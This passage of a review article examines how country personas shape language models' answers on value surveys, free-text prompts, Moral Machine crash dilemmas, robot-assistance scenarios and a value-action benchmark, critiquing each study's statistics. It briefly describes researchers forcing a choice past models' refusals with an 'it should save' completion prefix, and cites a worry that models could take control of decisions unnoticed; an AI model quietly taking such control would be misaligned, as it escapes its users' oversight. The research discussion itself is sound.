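and the soft score is the average credit. If a country's answer is 9 on a ten-point scale and the model answers 7, the hard score counts a miss and the soft score gives 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. On questions that ask for several items from a list, such as the qualities children should learn, credit depends on how many items match.

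GPT-4o's results as a man from Dhaka, with English prompts, show how the scores behave:

| GPT-4o as a Bangladeshi | Original options | Reversed options | Free text, stance demanded | Free text, no demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches out of 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Soft score | 85.0% | 61.9% | 81.9% | 61.6% |

With the options in their original order, eight exact matches scored one point each and two misses scored half a point in total, giving 85%. Reversing the options halved the number of exact matches, so models with personas can still be sensitive to option order, as Khan and colleagues found for models without them.

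The order may not explain the whole drop, because the printed questionnaires also differ in other ways. The abortion question uses "acceptable" in one version and "justifiable" in the other. The question about the second most important national goal has a new list of options in the original version but reuses the first list in the reversed version.

The two free-text formats differ by about 20 percentage points, nearly as much as the two multiple-choice formats do. Whether GPT-4o imitated a Bangladeshi better in free text or in a survey therefore depends on which versions we compare. Its score in free text with a stance demanded was 20 points higher than in the survey with reversed options, but its score in free text without that demand was 23 points lower than in the survey with the original options.

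### Whether free text is more accurate

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models match a country's values better when the format constrains them less. If they are right, this would be evidence against the idea that personas work only on surveys. Their main evidence is a count of how often each format gave the best score for a given model and country. The averages support the conclusion only weakly. The table shows the soft score with English prompts, averaged over the five models.

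| Persona | Original options | Reversed options | Free text, stance demanded | Free text, no demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 69% | 71% | 60% | 72% |
| Bangladesh | 73% | 73% | 78% | 72% |
| United States | 59% | 55% | 69% | 67% |
| All three | 67% | 66% | 69% | 70% |

Free text scored two or three points higher than the original options, and this advantage came from the American persona. For the German and Bangladeshi personas together, the original options averaged 71%, and the two free-text formats averaged 69% and 72%.

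Counting exact matches suggests the opposite. Each format produced 150 answers, from five models answering ten questions for each of three countries. The models matched the country's answer 65 times with the original options, 53 times with the options reversed, 56 times in free text when they had to take a stance, and 60 times in free text when they did not.

Moderate answers might explain why free text did better on the soft score but worse on exact matches. A model that always answered 5 on a ten-point scale would rarely match a country's answer exactly, but its soft score would be at least 0.44 on every question. If free text is more guarded than a bare number, the coder will tend to place it near the middle of the scale, which can raise the soft score even if the persona reflects German or Bangladeshi views no better.

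The number of wins is also weak evidence that free text does better. Free text had the best soft score in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and country. Two of the four formats are free text, so we would expect seven or eight wins if the format made no difference, and 15 coin tosses give ten or more heads about 15% of the time. Free text won in all five American combinations and in five of the ten for the other two countries.

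The best evidence for Kabir and colleagues' conclusion comes from the prompts in German. The German persona's soft score rose from 63% with the original options to 79% in free text when the prompts didn't demand a stance, and it rose for all five models. Reversing the options alone raised the score to 71%, which accounts for part of the gain, but free text still scored about eight points higher. The gain is sizeable, though it was measured on ten questions for one persona in one language.

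The Bengali results can't confirm or contradict it, because they appear to contain a copying error. In two versions of the preprint, the reversed-options scores for Bangladesh in Bengali are identical to the original-options scores in English for all five models. The two Bengali free-text columns likewise repeat the English scores from one column to the left. Fifteen pairs of scores are unlikely to match by chance. Unless the version published at EMNLP in November 2025 corrects them, these figures and any count of winners that includes them are too doubtful to rely on.

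### Ranking countries on Hofstede's dimensions

For Hofstede's questionnaire, Kabir and colleagues ranked the six dimensions within each country and correlated the model's ranking with the published one. Free text gave the highest correlation in two-thirds of these comparisons, and only free text produced statistically significant correlations.

However, this test has a flaw in its arithmetic. Hofstede's formula combines the average answers to four questions and then adds a constant:

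score = a × (Q1 − Q2) + b × (Q3 − Q4) + C

Each dimension has its own constant C, and Kabir and colleagues say they used rankings because the exact values are not public. The constant doesn't affect comparisons between countries on one dimension, since it adds the same amount to every country's score, but it can change the order of dimensions within a country. Suppose a persona's answers give 20 for individualism and 30 for indulgence before the constants are added. If the constants are 40 and 10, the scores become 60 and 40, and individualism now ranks above indulgence.

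Their second test avoids the problem by ranking Germany, Bangladesh and the United States on each dimension. A correlation of 1 means the personas put the countries in the right order, and −1 means the order is backwards. The table gives the average over the five models.

| Dimension | Original options | Reversed options | Free text, stance demanded | Free text, no demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
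| Power distance | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Indulgence | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Masculinity | −0.10 | −0.37 | −0.17 | −0.35 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.57 | 0.10 | −0.75 | −0.30 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

On average, the original options did best. Kabir and colleagues report more significant results for free text, but three countries are too few to establish much significance. Three countries can be ordered in only six ways, so a random order is exactly right one time in six, well above the usual significance threshold of one in twenty.

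These results are more informative about transfer than the soft scores. On individualism, the personas' answers put the countries in roughly the right order whether they chose an option or wrote a text. On uncertainty avoidance (how far a society prefers clear rules to ambiguity), the order was mostly correct in the original survey but mostly backwards in free text. All five models reversed the order when the prompt demanded a stance.

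Models from four different companies are unlikely to share a misconception that appears only in free text. The prompts or the coding seem more likely causes. The original options for "How often do you feel nervous or tense?" run from "always" to "never", while the free-text version asks for an opinion on "I always feel nervous or tense." If the coder or a later calculation reversed the scale for such a question, the order of the countries could reverse too.

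### Persona or forecast

Some of the free-text prompts may also have changed the task. In Kabir and colleagues' illustration of their method, the model imagines that it is a man from Berlin and then gives its opinion on the statement "For the Germans, having pleasant people to work with is of utmost importance." The statement is about what Germans value, so an opinion on it is closer to a forecast than to a persona's own answer. Their full list of prompts omits "For the Germans", so it's unclear which wording the models received.

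In Wedgwood and colleagues' survey tests, forecasts were usually more accurate than personas. If Kabir and colleagues used the "For the Germans" wording, a better result in free text could come solely from asking the model for a forecast. The ten map questions don't have this problem, since none of their printed free-text versions asks about a nationality in general.

A man who disagrees that "abortion is always justifiable" might put abortion anywhere from 1 to 9 on the survey's scale, and he could explain his disagreement in a paragraph without revealing which number he would pick. The coder has to work out how justifiable he thinks abortion is from his response to an extreme position.

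### Turning a text into a survey answer

All of these free-text scores depend on GPT-4o's coding, which Kabir and colleagues checked in two ways. The first two authors read 200 of the texts and agreed with 95.7% of GPT-4o's codes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet independently coded 100 of the texts, and its agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

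Errors at this rate do little damage if they are random. Take a question with two possible stances, and suppose that the coder misreads a share e of the texts, equally often in each direction. If a share p of the texts really agree, the measured share is

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × p

The first e is the same with and without a persona, so it disappears when we subtract one from the other:

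measured persona effect = (1 − 2e) × true persona effect

If 4.3% of texts were misread at random, a true effect of 0.30 on a two-option question would appear as 0.27. Most of Kabir and colleagues' questions have more than two options, so this is only a rough guide, but random misreading alone would not make a persona effect vanish or change direction.

Errors that lean one way are more dangerous. Kabir and colleagues found that people and GPT-4o disagreed mainly when scoring texts about God, homosexuality and abortion, which all use the ten-point scale. The human readers often struggled to assign any number to a hedged text, while GPT-4o readily supplied one. High agreement on the clear texts is little evidence that GPT-4o scores the hedged ones accurately, and we would expect Germany and Bangladesh to differ most on religion and sexual morality.

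The text may also reveal the persona's country. In the example printed by Kabir and colleagues, the text describes religion as a personal choice and mentions Germany's history of religious diversity. That mention may lead a coder to interpret ambiguous passages according to expectations about Germans. The human readers didn't know which model had written a text, but they could still see clues to the country. Removing place names and nationalities before coding would reduce this risk.

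The same printed example also gives the coder the reversed scale for the importance of God, on which 10 means "not at all important". Kabir and colleagues describe converting the reversed multiple-choice answers back to the original scale, but do not mention doing so for the coded texts. If they skipped this step, a devout text would count as irreligious.

### When the text takes no side

A free-text answer may also take no stance. Kabir and colleagues could not classify 5% to 7% of the texts by German and American personas, mostly ones about God and abortion, but they could classify every text by a Bangladeshi persona. They suggest this reflects the countries' values, because people in Germany and the United States tend to treat such matters as private choices. To test this idea, they added the Philippines, which is close to Bangladesh on the cultural map, and could again classify every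 text.

No multiple-choice format could have revealed this persona effect. But the German and American personas are closer to how these models answer by default, so the hedging in their answers may be how the models usually write.

Another study found no such pattern. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) told GPT-4o to "respond as someone from [country] would" for the United States, China, Japan and India. They used 72 two-option questions from a collection of international survey questions. GPT-4o answered with an option's number, with its reasoning followed by an answer, or with free text in one of ten scenarios, such as an editorial, a social media post or a reply to a radio host.

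| GPT-4o's persona | Similarity, number only | Similarity, reasoning first | Similarity, free text | Free texts with no classifiable stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 29% |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 40% |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 31% |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 32% |

Here the American persona produced the fewest unclassifiable texts. Under Kabir and colleagues' explanation, it should have produced more than the Indian persona, since India is the more traditional society. The two studies used different questions, so this result doesn't refute the explanation, but it gives us reason to doubt that unclassifiable texts reflect a country's values.

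The rates are also far higher than the 5% to 7% that Kabir and colleagues report. The answer scales probably explain some of the difference. A coder can score "it depends" as a 5 or 6 on a ten-point scale, but with only two options it must pick one or mark the text unclassifiable. A low rate of unclassifiable texts can therefore mean that the coder gave hedged answers a score.

### What improved GPT-4o's answers

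Bravansky and colleagues also found that free-text answers matched the human answers slightly better than bare numbers did. The gain was 0.04 or 0.05 in each country, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

The whole improvement could come from writing something before committing to an answer, rather than from removing the options. When GPT-4o gave its reasoning first but still had to choose one of two options (the middle column of similarities), its answers were at least as close to the human ones as in free text, in all four countries.

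More varied answers could also raise the similarity. With two options, the measure is 1 minus the difference between the share of people and the share of model answers in favor of the first option. If 65% of a country agrees with a statement, a model that always agrees has a similarity of 0.65, while one that agrees 80% of the time has a similarity of 0.85. GPT-4o's answers could vary more because the ten scenarios differ, without reflecting any more knowledge of Japan or India.

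Bravansky and colleagues also had to leave out texts that took no side. Suppose a Chinese persona writes 100 texts on one question, of which 48 agree, 12 disagree and 40 take no side. Leaving out those 40 gives 80% agreement. If all 40 had been made to choose, agreement could have been anywhere from 48% to 88%. A multiple-choice format does require a choice, so the agreement rates in the two formats are based on different sets of answers.

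Neither Bravansky and colleagues nor Kabir and colleagues asked the same questions without a country, so their results don't show how much the persona changed the answers in any format. This matters most for the American persona in Kabir and colleagues' study, which gained the most from free text. Free text could have made the persona more effective, or the models may equally have moved back towards their default views, which tend to resemble American ones. Running the same prompts without a country would distinguish these explanations.

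### Consistency without a persona

A persona's answers can hardly be more stable across formats than the model's own answers, so studies of models without personas are also relevant. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about consistency than Röttger and colleagues. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, including translations, on more than 300 topics, and put them to models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Command R. The topics came from the United States, China, Germany and Japan, but the models were not given country personas.

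Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent across rephrasings, translations and the change from multiple choice to free text. They were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, and for the fine-tuned models that people normally use, consistency varied widely by topic. Llama 3, for example, gave nearly identical answers on women's rights but very inconsistent ones on euthanasia. A persona study that tested only broadly accepted values could therefore overstate how well personas transfer.

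Models were generally somewhat less consistent in free text than in multiple choice. Within a topic, two models' answers were 27% and 57% more consistent when they chose from options, and only Llama 2 was less consistent that way. These percentages describe consistency within a format, so a model that supported euthanasia in every multiple-choice answer and opposed it in every essay would still score as perfectly consistent. Moore and colleagues measure agreement between formats separately, and that measure is the relevant one for transfer.

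The coding of the free-text answers was also less certain. Llama 3 judged the stance of each answer, and its agreement with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o had a median kappa of 0.7. Some of the extra inconsistency in free text may have come from Llama 3's coding.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found much less consistency in five families of small models (7 to 9 billion parameters). They too used no country personas. The models' short answers were choices in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status. A choice to disclose counted in favour of honesty and courage and against privacy and independence. Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, an algorithm designed to rate players in team games, to turn many such choices into a strength for each of 301 values. They treated each value as a player and the values behind the chosen action as the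 winning team.

For the long answers, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma and put those based on their most preferred values first. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier scored higher. With ten arguments, a value scored −0.2 if it first appeared in the second and −0.8 if it first appeared in the eighth. Averaging these scores over the dilemmas gave a second ranking of the values.

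The two rankings correlated only weakly. Changing the number of arguments also changed the ranking. The rankings from lists of 10 and 20 arguments were more similar to each other than to the ranking from lists of 5. Text length can evidently matter as much as removing the answer options, so a persona study should hold length constant or test several lengths.

Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. A person might mention privacy first because it is the obvious objection and then decide that honesty matters more. The models had instructions to put their preferred values first, but small models don't always follow such instructions. Unreliable rankings also limit how high a correlation can go:

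observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first ranking × reliability of second ranking)

Reliability here is how well a ranking correlates with a repeat of itself. If two rankings reflect exactly the same values but each has a reliability of 0.5, they will correlate at only 0.5. Nair and Wang found that one model, OLMo 7B, produced very different long-form rankings from one sample to the next, and they suggest that this may explain why those rankings correlated weakly with the model's short answers.

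These results are compatible with those of Moore and colleagues, who asked whether a larger model stays on the same side of a question. Nair and Wang asked whether a small model keeps hundreds of values in the same order, which is much harder. For example, a model could recommend disclosure in every format but give honesty as the reason in one and compassion in another.

### From opinions to advice

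Both free-text studies with country personas still prompt the model for an opinion on a stated proposition. People seeking advice usually don't ask for one. A woman deciding whether to move away from her elderly parents for a job doesn't ask for a view on family duty, and the response may not contain one. The model's values show in what it recommends and which reasons it mentions, so the coder has to infer more than in a text about whether abortion is justifiable.

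Kabir and colleagues describe two earlier studies that came closer to this. In one, from 2024, Bhatt and Diaz had six models write stories and answer open questions for 193 nationalities, producing more than 370,000 stories and 3.6 million answers. The texts varied by nationality and included culturally relevant details, but the differences correlated only weakly with the countries' values as measured by surveys. For example, a story can mention a country's food and festivals without its characters' choices reflecting that country's values.

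In the other study, also from 2024, Kharchenko and colleagues asked models to advise people from 36 countries on problems with two choices, one matching each side of a Hofstede dimension. The models could distinguish the countries' values, but their advice did not always reflect them. For example, a model can identify a society as one that puts family before career and still advise someone from that society to put career first.

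## Country personas in moral dilemmas

A dilemma with two options makes a model choose, whereas a request for advice lets it discuss family and career without recommending either. Researchers can count these choices, and often compare them across countries using human data from an online experiment about self-driving cars.

### The Moral Machine

Visitors to a website called the Moral Machine saw a self-driving car that would kill one of two groups and chose which group it should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports 40 million such decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The groups varied in size, age, sex and several other attributes, so the choices show how much weight people gave to each.

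The usual measure of that weight is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age it is

AMCE(age) = P(spare the young) − P(spare the elderly)

averaged over everything else that varied. It runs from −1 (always spare the elderly) to 1 (always spare the young), and 0 means no preference. Since one of the two groups always survives, someone who spares the young in a share p of these choices has an AMCE of 2p − 1. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, give the worldwide figure for age as 0.49, which means that participants spared the young about 75% of the time.

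The same calculation works for a language model. The researcher describes thousands of crashes in words, records which group the model spares in each, and computes the AMCEs from these choices, without asking it directly about age or status.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the nine preferences that Awad and colleagues found, from strongest to weakest: people over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the elderly, the law-abiding over law-breakers, high social status over low, the fit over the overweight, women over men, pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving. People all over the world shared these preferences, but their strength varied. For example, people in Western countries tended to care more about the number of lives than people in Asian or Latin American countries did.

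Ng and Kasneci checked the 130 countries with published results and found that all of them lean the same way on the main attributes, favouring the larger group, the young and people of higher status. Japan had the weakest preference for the larger group, with an AMCE of 0.374, so Japanese participants still spared it about 69% of the time. A model with no information about any country could therefore get all of these directions right, but a country persona could help it match the strength of each country's preferences.

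### The same crashes in 107 languages

In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) turned the Moral Machine into MultiTP, a test for language models. They wrote 460 scenarios in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate and presented the two groups in each scenario in both orders. Because models often refuse to choose who should die, the researchers ended each prompt with the start of an answer, "it should save", for the model to complete.

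They recorded how often each model spared people over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the elderly, the fit over the less fit, and people of higher status over those of lower status. That gives six shares between 0 and 1 for the model and six for the people of a country. The misalignment score is the straight-line distance between them:

misalignment = √[(p₁ − h₁)² + … + (p₆ − h₆)²]

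where p is the model's share and h the human one. It can't exceed √6, or 2.45.

Only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6, all of them versions of Llama 3 or 3.1. A model would score 0.6 if it missed the human share by about 25 percentage points on every attribute. GPT-4o mini did worst, mostly because it made the same choice nearly every time. For instance, it always spared people over pets, while human participants occasionally spared the pets.

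The misalignment score penalizes decisive models heavily. If 75% of people spare the young, a model that always spares the young misses by 25 points on age. A model that decides by coin toss misses by the same amount, even though the first model agrees with the majority in every country. A persona that lowers a model's misalignment may therefore only have made the model less decisive.

MultiTP shows that a model's verdicts can change with the language, but it contains no personas, so it can't show a persona effect. Llama 3.1 70B had a misalignment of 0.38 in Chinese, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish, and it gave more weight to animals in Georgian and Filipino than in most other languages. Translation can also change how a scenario reads, so these differences may not come from anything the model associates with the countries. The human data are grouped by country and the model's answers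 by language, so the United States and Britain have the same English model answers even though their people may differ.

Rewording the scenarios also changed some verdicts. Jin and colleagues tested five paraphrases of each on two Llama 3 models in 14 languages. At least four of the five versions produced the same answer for 75.9% of the scenarios, compared with the 37.5% expected from coin tosses.

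### What fourteen personas did to the verdicts

In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave seven opposing pairs of personas to GPT-4o (the May 2024 version), GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B. The pairs were older and younger, less and more educated, male and female, richer and poorer, conservative and progressive, non-religious and very religious, and Western and Eastern. A typical prompt began "You are a conservative person" and asked for responses that mirrored the persona's knowledge and abilities. The researchers generated 10,000 crash scenarios and gave them to the models with and without personas.

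For each pair, they measured the straight-line distance between the two personas' AMCEs for the nine preferences. The distance is 0 if the personas agree on all nine and 6 if they are at opposite extremes on all nine.

Political personas changed all three models' choices the most. GPT-4o's conservative and progressive personas were 0.48 apart, and much of that distance came from social status. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status, while the progressive one favoured people of lower status. If status accounted for the whole distance, the conservative persona would have spared the higher-status person in 24 more of every 100 choices than the progressive one.

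Among the human participants, conservatives and progressives hardly differed. Preferences differed most by age and sex, but no group reversed any of the nine preferences. Personas reversed some of these preferences in every model, more often in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 than in GPT-4o.

Part of this exaggeration may come from comparing the persona with people who hold more moderate views. Human participants placed themselves on a slider between conservative and progressive, and many chose a point near the middle. The persona is described only as conservative, with no age, job or family to moderate its answers. One-sentence country personas similarly exaggerated national differences in Chae and colleagues' surveys.

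The personas' attributes included nationality, which was grouped into two pools. The Western personas were American, Brazilian, German, British, Russian, Canadian, Italian, Australian, Polish and Spanish. The Eastern personas were Japanese, Korean, Indian, Chinese, Taiwanese, Indonesian, Malaysian, Saudi, Emirati and Hong Konger. Kim and colleagues report only one result for each pool, so a Japanese persona and a Saudi persona could have shifted GPT-4o's responses in opposite directions without the average showing it.

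They also measured how far each persona was from the matching human group:

| Model | No persona | Western personas | Eastern personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.852 | 0.837 | 0.717 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.015 | 0.783 | 0.694 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.225 | 1.095 | 1.180 |

Both kinds of persona brought all three models closer to people. But the human comparison group changes with the persona, so a smaller distance could mean that the Eastern average was already closer to GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-3.5 also came closer with 13 of its 14 personas, including the male, female, rich and poor ones. For that model, being told to answer as almost any kind of person may have mattered more than where the person came from.

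Llama 2's figures are weaker still. It gave a clear choice in 93% of scenarios without a persona, but in only 22% with a Western persona, 33% with an Eastern one and 6% with a very religious one. A persona that changes which dilemmas a model answers can change its average even if its verdict on each dilemma stays the same.

### Robots that choose whom to help

Ng and Kasneci's audit, which they presented in June 2026, compares individual countries. It replaces the fatal crash with a robot that can help only one of two parties. There were nine scenarios:

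| Robot's job | More people or fewer | Younger or older | Higher or lower status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Therapy for three residents with dementia, or for one | Comforting an autistic child, or a grandparent with dementia | Rehabilitation for a chief executive, or for a homeless patient |
| Education | Tutoring five failing students, or two | One respirator for a student in their 20s, or for one in their 70s | A robotics kit for a science champion, or for an ordinary student |
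| Public services | Clearing a smoky corridor for three wheelchair users, or for one | Renewing benefits for a young adult, or for an older one | The last ticket for a celebrity, or for an ordinary traveller |

The countries were the United States, Mexico, China and Japan, and the prompts for each were in its main language. The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, none of which was new at the time. Each model answered every version of every scenario 100 times, for a total of 57,600 decisions.

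Ng and Kasneci had no human answers to these scenarios, so they used human answers from the Moral Machine instead. The scores below range from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest, among 117 countries.

| Human preference | United States | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
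| Higher status | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

They then asked whether the model put the countries in the same order. Four countries make six pairs. A pair is concordant if the country with the stronger human preference also has the higher share in the model's choices, and discordant if the order is reversed. The measure is a version of Kendall's τ:

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

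Suppose a model helps the larger group in all 100 runs each for the United States and Mexico, 90 for China and 95 for Japan. The United States and Mexico are tied, China and Japan are in the wrong order, and the other four pairs are in the right order. The score is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, divided by all six pairs, which is (4 − 1)/6, or 0.5. A model that ignored the country would score 0.

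The models answered under four kinds of prompt. The first described the scenario without naming a country. The second added that the robot was in a particular country, served local citizens and made decisions that typically reflected local values. The third added a request to reason step by step. The fourth added contrasting examples of which side people in the country often favour and when they might favour the other.

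| Prompt | τ across the four models |
|---|---|
| Plain | +0.051 |
| Country named | +0.051 |
| Country named, with reasoning | −0.079 |
| Country named, with reasoning and contrasting examples | +0.319 |

Naming the country did not change the overall τ. GPT-4o's τ fell from +0.056 to −0.111, so the τ values of the other three models must have risen by about the same amount combined.

GPT-4o's fall is smaller than it seems, because its score for each kind of prompt rests on only 54 pairs of countries (six in each of nine scenarios). A τ of +0.056 means it ordered three more pairs correctly than incorrectly, and −0.111 means it ordered six more incorrectly than correctly. A difference between 97 and 98 choices out of 100 also counts as much as one between 10 and 90. The result is good evidence that the label didn't help GPT-4o, but weak evidence that the label made its answers worse.

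### What a bare country label leaves out

The audit's instruction tells a robot where it works and whose norms to reflect, whereas a country persona tells the model to be someone from that country. A robot in Tokyo might follow its maker's rules, while a person from Tokyo would presumably follow their own. Even without the instruction, the language of the prompt, such as Japanese, already hinted at the country. The result therefore shows only what an explicit label added to that hint, and on average it added nothing useful.

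One reason is that many answers were too one-sided for a label to change. When GPT-4o had to choose between a larger and a smaller group, the share of answers that helped the larger group was the same for a country as for the others in 83% of cases, usually because it always helped the larger group. A preference already at 100% can't get stronger with an American persona, and a short phrase about local values evidently did little to weaken it with a Japanese one.

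The contrasting examples worked better because they supplied information missing from the label. They described each country's tendency to match the Moral Machine scores that Ng and Kasneci used to grade the answers. A model could improve by following these descriptions, without knowing anything about China or Mexico. Ng and Kasneci argue against this explanation because the gains were uneven. DeepSeek R1 and Gemini gained over 0.4, Mistral gained 0.24 and GPT-4o gained nothing. On dilemmas about numbers, the models got the order right less often than before.

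But the models could also produce this pattern by following the hints. The published example of a hint says that people in the country often favour the larger group. If the hints for all four countries were similar, they would have pushed every answer towards the larger group and made more answers identical across countries. The share of identical answers did rise on those dilemmas, from 46% to 56%. A researcher could test what information the models already had by asking them to predict which country favours the young more strongly.

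The robot's choices depended far more on the model it used than on the country label. On the American status dilemmas, DeepSeek R1 chose the higher-status person about 3% of the time and Gemini about 90%. Choices also varied by situation. In Chinese, the models mostly favoured the child over the grandparent in the care scenario but the older adult over the younger one in the benefits scenario. Each combination of job and dilemma had only one scenario, so it is impossible to tell whether the models interpreted "age" the same way in both.

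Ng and Kasneci also report that models did nearly twice as well for English and Spanish as for Chinese and Japanese. This gap depends on their definition of success, which required the model both to rank the country correctly against the others and to choose the larger, younger or higher-status side at least half the time. If we count every case in which the ranking was more right than wrong, the shares are 39% for the United States, 40% for Mexico, 37% for China and 44% for Japan. Countries with strong preferences do well on the stricter count partly because a model that always picks the popular side ranks them at the top.

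The popular side was also always option A. To check for a bias towards that position, Ng and Kasneci subtracted the same small amount from every share and found that τ hardly changed. But this leaves the order of the countries almost unchanged, so the check couldn't have found a bias that was stronger in one language than another. Swapping the options would have tested for such a bias.

### Models match people mainly where people agree

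The same difficulty with strength appears in everyday dilemmas. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, for example by refusing to pay for a brother's degree. For each dilemma, they compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable.

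The models' shares were close to the commenters' when nearly all commenters agreed, but when commenters were almost evenly split, even the GPT models, the best of the single models, were off by about 34 percentage points. As in MultiTP, part of the gap comes from models repeating one answer, which produces a small error when people agree and a large one when they are divided.

This dataset has no country personas. Russo and colleagues tried personas based on the commenters' age and sex, but these did no better than the best models without personas. The dataset still suggests where country personas are likely to struggle. Naming a country can matter only where countries differ. In the Moral Machine, countries differ in how divided their people are, and a model with one fixed answer can't reproduce that division.

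### Whether a survey answer should predict a verdict

A person's answers to the survey questions need not imply any view on the moral dilemmas. The ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map cover God, abortion, trust and national pride, among other things, while Moral Machine respondents choose whether to save an executive or a homeless person. Someone can be devout, patriotic and distrustful of strangers without having a view on that choice. Combining these results with the survey studies therefore doesn't show that country personas work on surveys but fail to transfer to dilemmas.

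Even the closest pairs match only loosely. A person who wants more respect for authority might be more likely to spare the executive, but people can respect the powerful without thinking that their lives are worth more.

Requiring the two persona effects to have the same sign also doesn't work here, because it assumes both tasks measure the same value. Suppose a Jordanian persona raises the importance of God by 0.30 and lowers the share of choices that spare the young by 0.10. The effects have opposite signs, so the persona appears not to transfer. If we instead count the choices that spare the elderly, the second effect becomes +0.10, and the persona appears to transfer.

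Human data can settle which direction to expect. Let r be the correlation, across countries, between people's survey answers and their verdicts. Transfer then means

r × E(survey, c) × E(dilemma, c) > 0

If people in more religious countries spare the elderly more often, a persona that makes a model more religious should do the same. If r is close to zero, there is nothing to expect, and four outcomes are possible:

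| Among people, across countries | In the model | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| The two are linked | The effects follow the link | The persona transfers |
| The two are linked | The effects don't follow it | The persona fails to transfer |
| The two are not linked | The effects move together anyway | The model has added a link that people don't show |
| The two are not linked | The effects show no pattern | There was nothing to transfer |

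With Kim and colleagues' political personas, GPT-4o added a link between politics and the value of a high-status life, although conservatives and progressives in the human data gave similar verdicts. Researchers who looked only at the model might have praised its consistency.

It isn't clear how strong the links are in humans. Awad and colleagues found that national differences in the Moral Machine correlate with institutions and deep cultural traits, so verdicts have some relation to culture. A separate study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), analysed 70,000 responses to three classic dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. It found the same broad pattern in every country, but the strength of the pattern was closely associated with relational mobility, or how freely people in a society can form new relationships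 and leave old ones. None of the ten map questions covers relational mobility. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, notes that few studies have directly examined cultural differences in people's responses.

This also makes negative results hard to interpret. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) mainly presents a method for bringing models closer to the MultiTP data. It also reports that describing a country's WVS values to Phi-4 barely changed the model's average misalignment, which was 0.452 with the description and 0.454 without it. Perhaps Phi-4 failed to apply the values, or perhaps those values have little to do with whom to save in a crash.

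The Moral Machine's country data and the WVS are both public, so a researcher could calculate r for every country that appears in both before testing any model. Ten survey questions and nine preferences make 90 pairs, and at the usual significance threshold four or five would look linked by chance, so the researcher should choose the pairs in advance. Alternatively, the researcher could rewrite the survey questions as dilemmas, so that both tasks concern the same value.

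## Stated values compared with chosen actions

In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) wrote a large set of questions called ValueActionLens. For each value, they asked a model how far it agreed with the value and then which of two actions related to that value it would take.

Shen and colleagues used a list of 56 values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including equality, wealth, honesty and obedience. They placed each value in 132 contexts, one for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics such as work, religion and health. For every value in every context, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, giving 14,784 actions. Both tasks used a country persona ("Suppose you are from the United States") and eight wordings, and Shen and colleagues averaged the results across the wordings.

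In one item, a model with an Indian persona considered the value "social power", defined as control over others and dominance, in the context of work. The model disagreed with this value but then chose the action that begins "I make decisions for my team, delegate tasks effectively" and goes on to enforcing deadlines. Shen and colleagues count this as a value-action gap and see a risk that models will take control of decisions without people noticing.

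But many managers do this every day, and people who dislike dominance can still set deadlines. Another of their examples has the same weakness. A model with an American persona endorsed loyalty, then chose to criticise members of its religious group in public rather than support them "in every instance". Few people would say that loyalty requires support in every instance.

Shen and colleagues checked whether the actions fit the values. They recruited 27 people from nine of the countries to judge 90 actions, ten per country. Overall, 88% of the actions reflected the intended stance, but only seven of the ten Egyptian ones did. Nobody from Pakistan, Nigeria or Uganda took part.

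### What the alignment rate counts

The simplest of the three measures is the distance between the two answers. If v is the model's average agreement with a value and a is its average choice of action, on the same scale, then

distance = |v − a|

The ranking sorts the 56 values by this distance within a context, to show where the gap is largest. For the alignment rate, Shen and colleagues reduced each answer to "agree" or "disagree" and computed an F1 score, a common measure of how well two sets of labels match:

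F1 = 2R / (2R + M)

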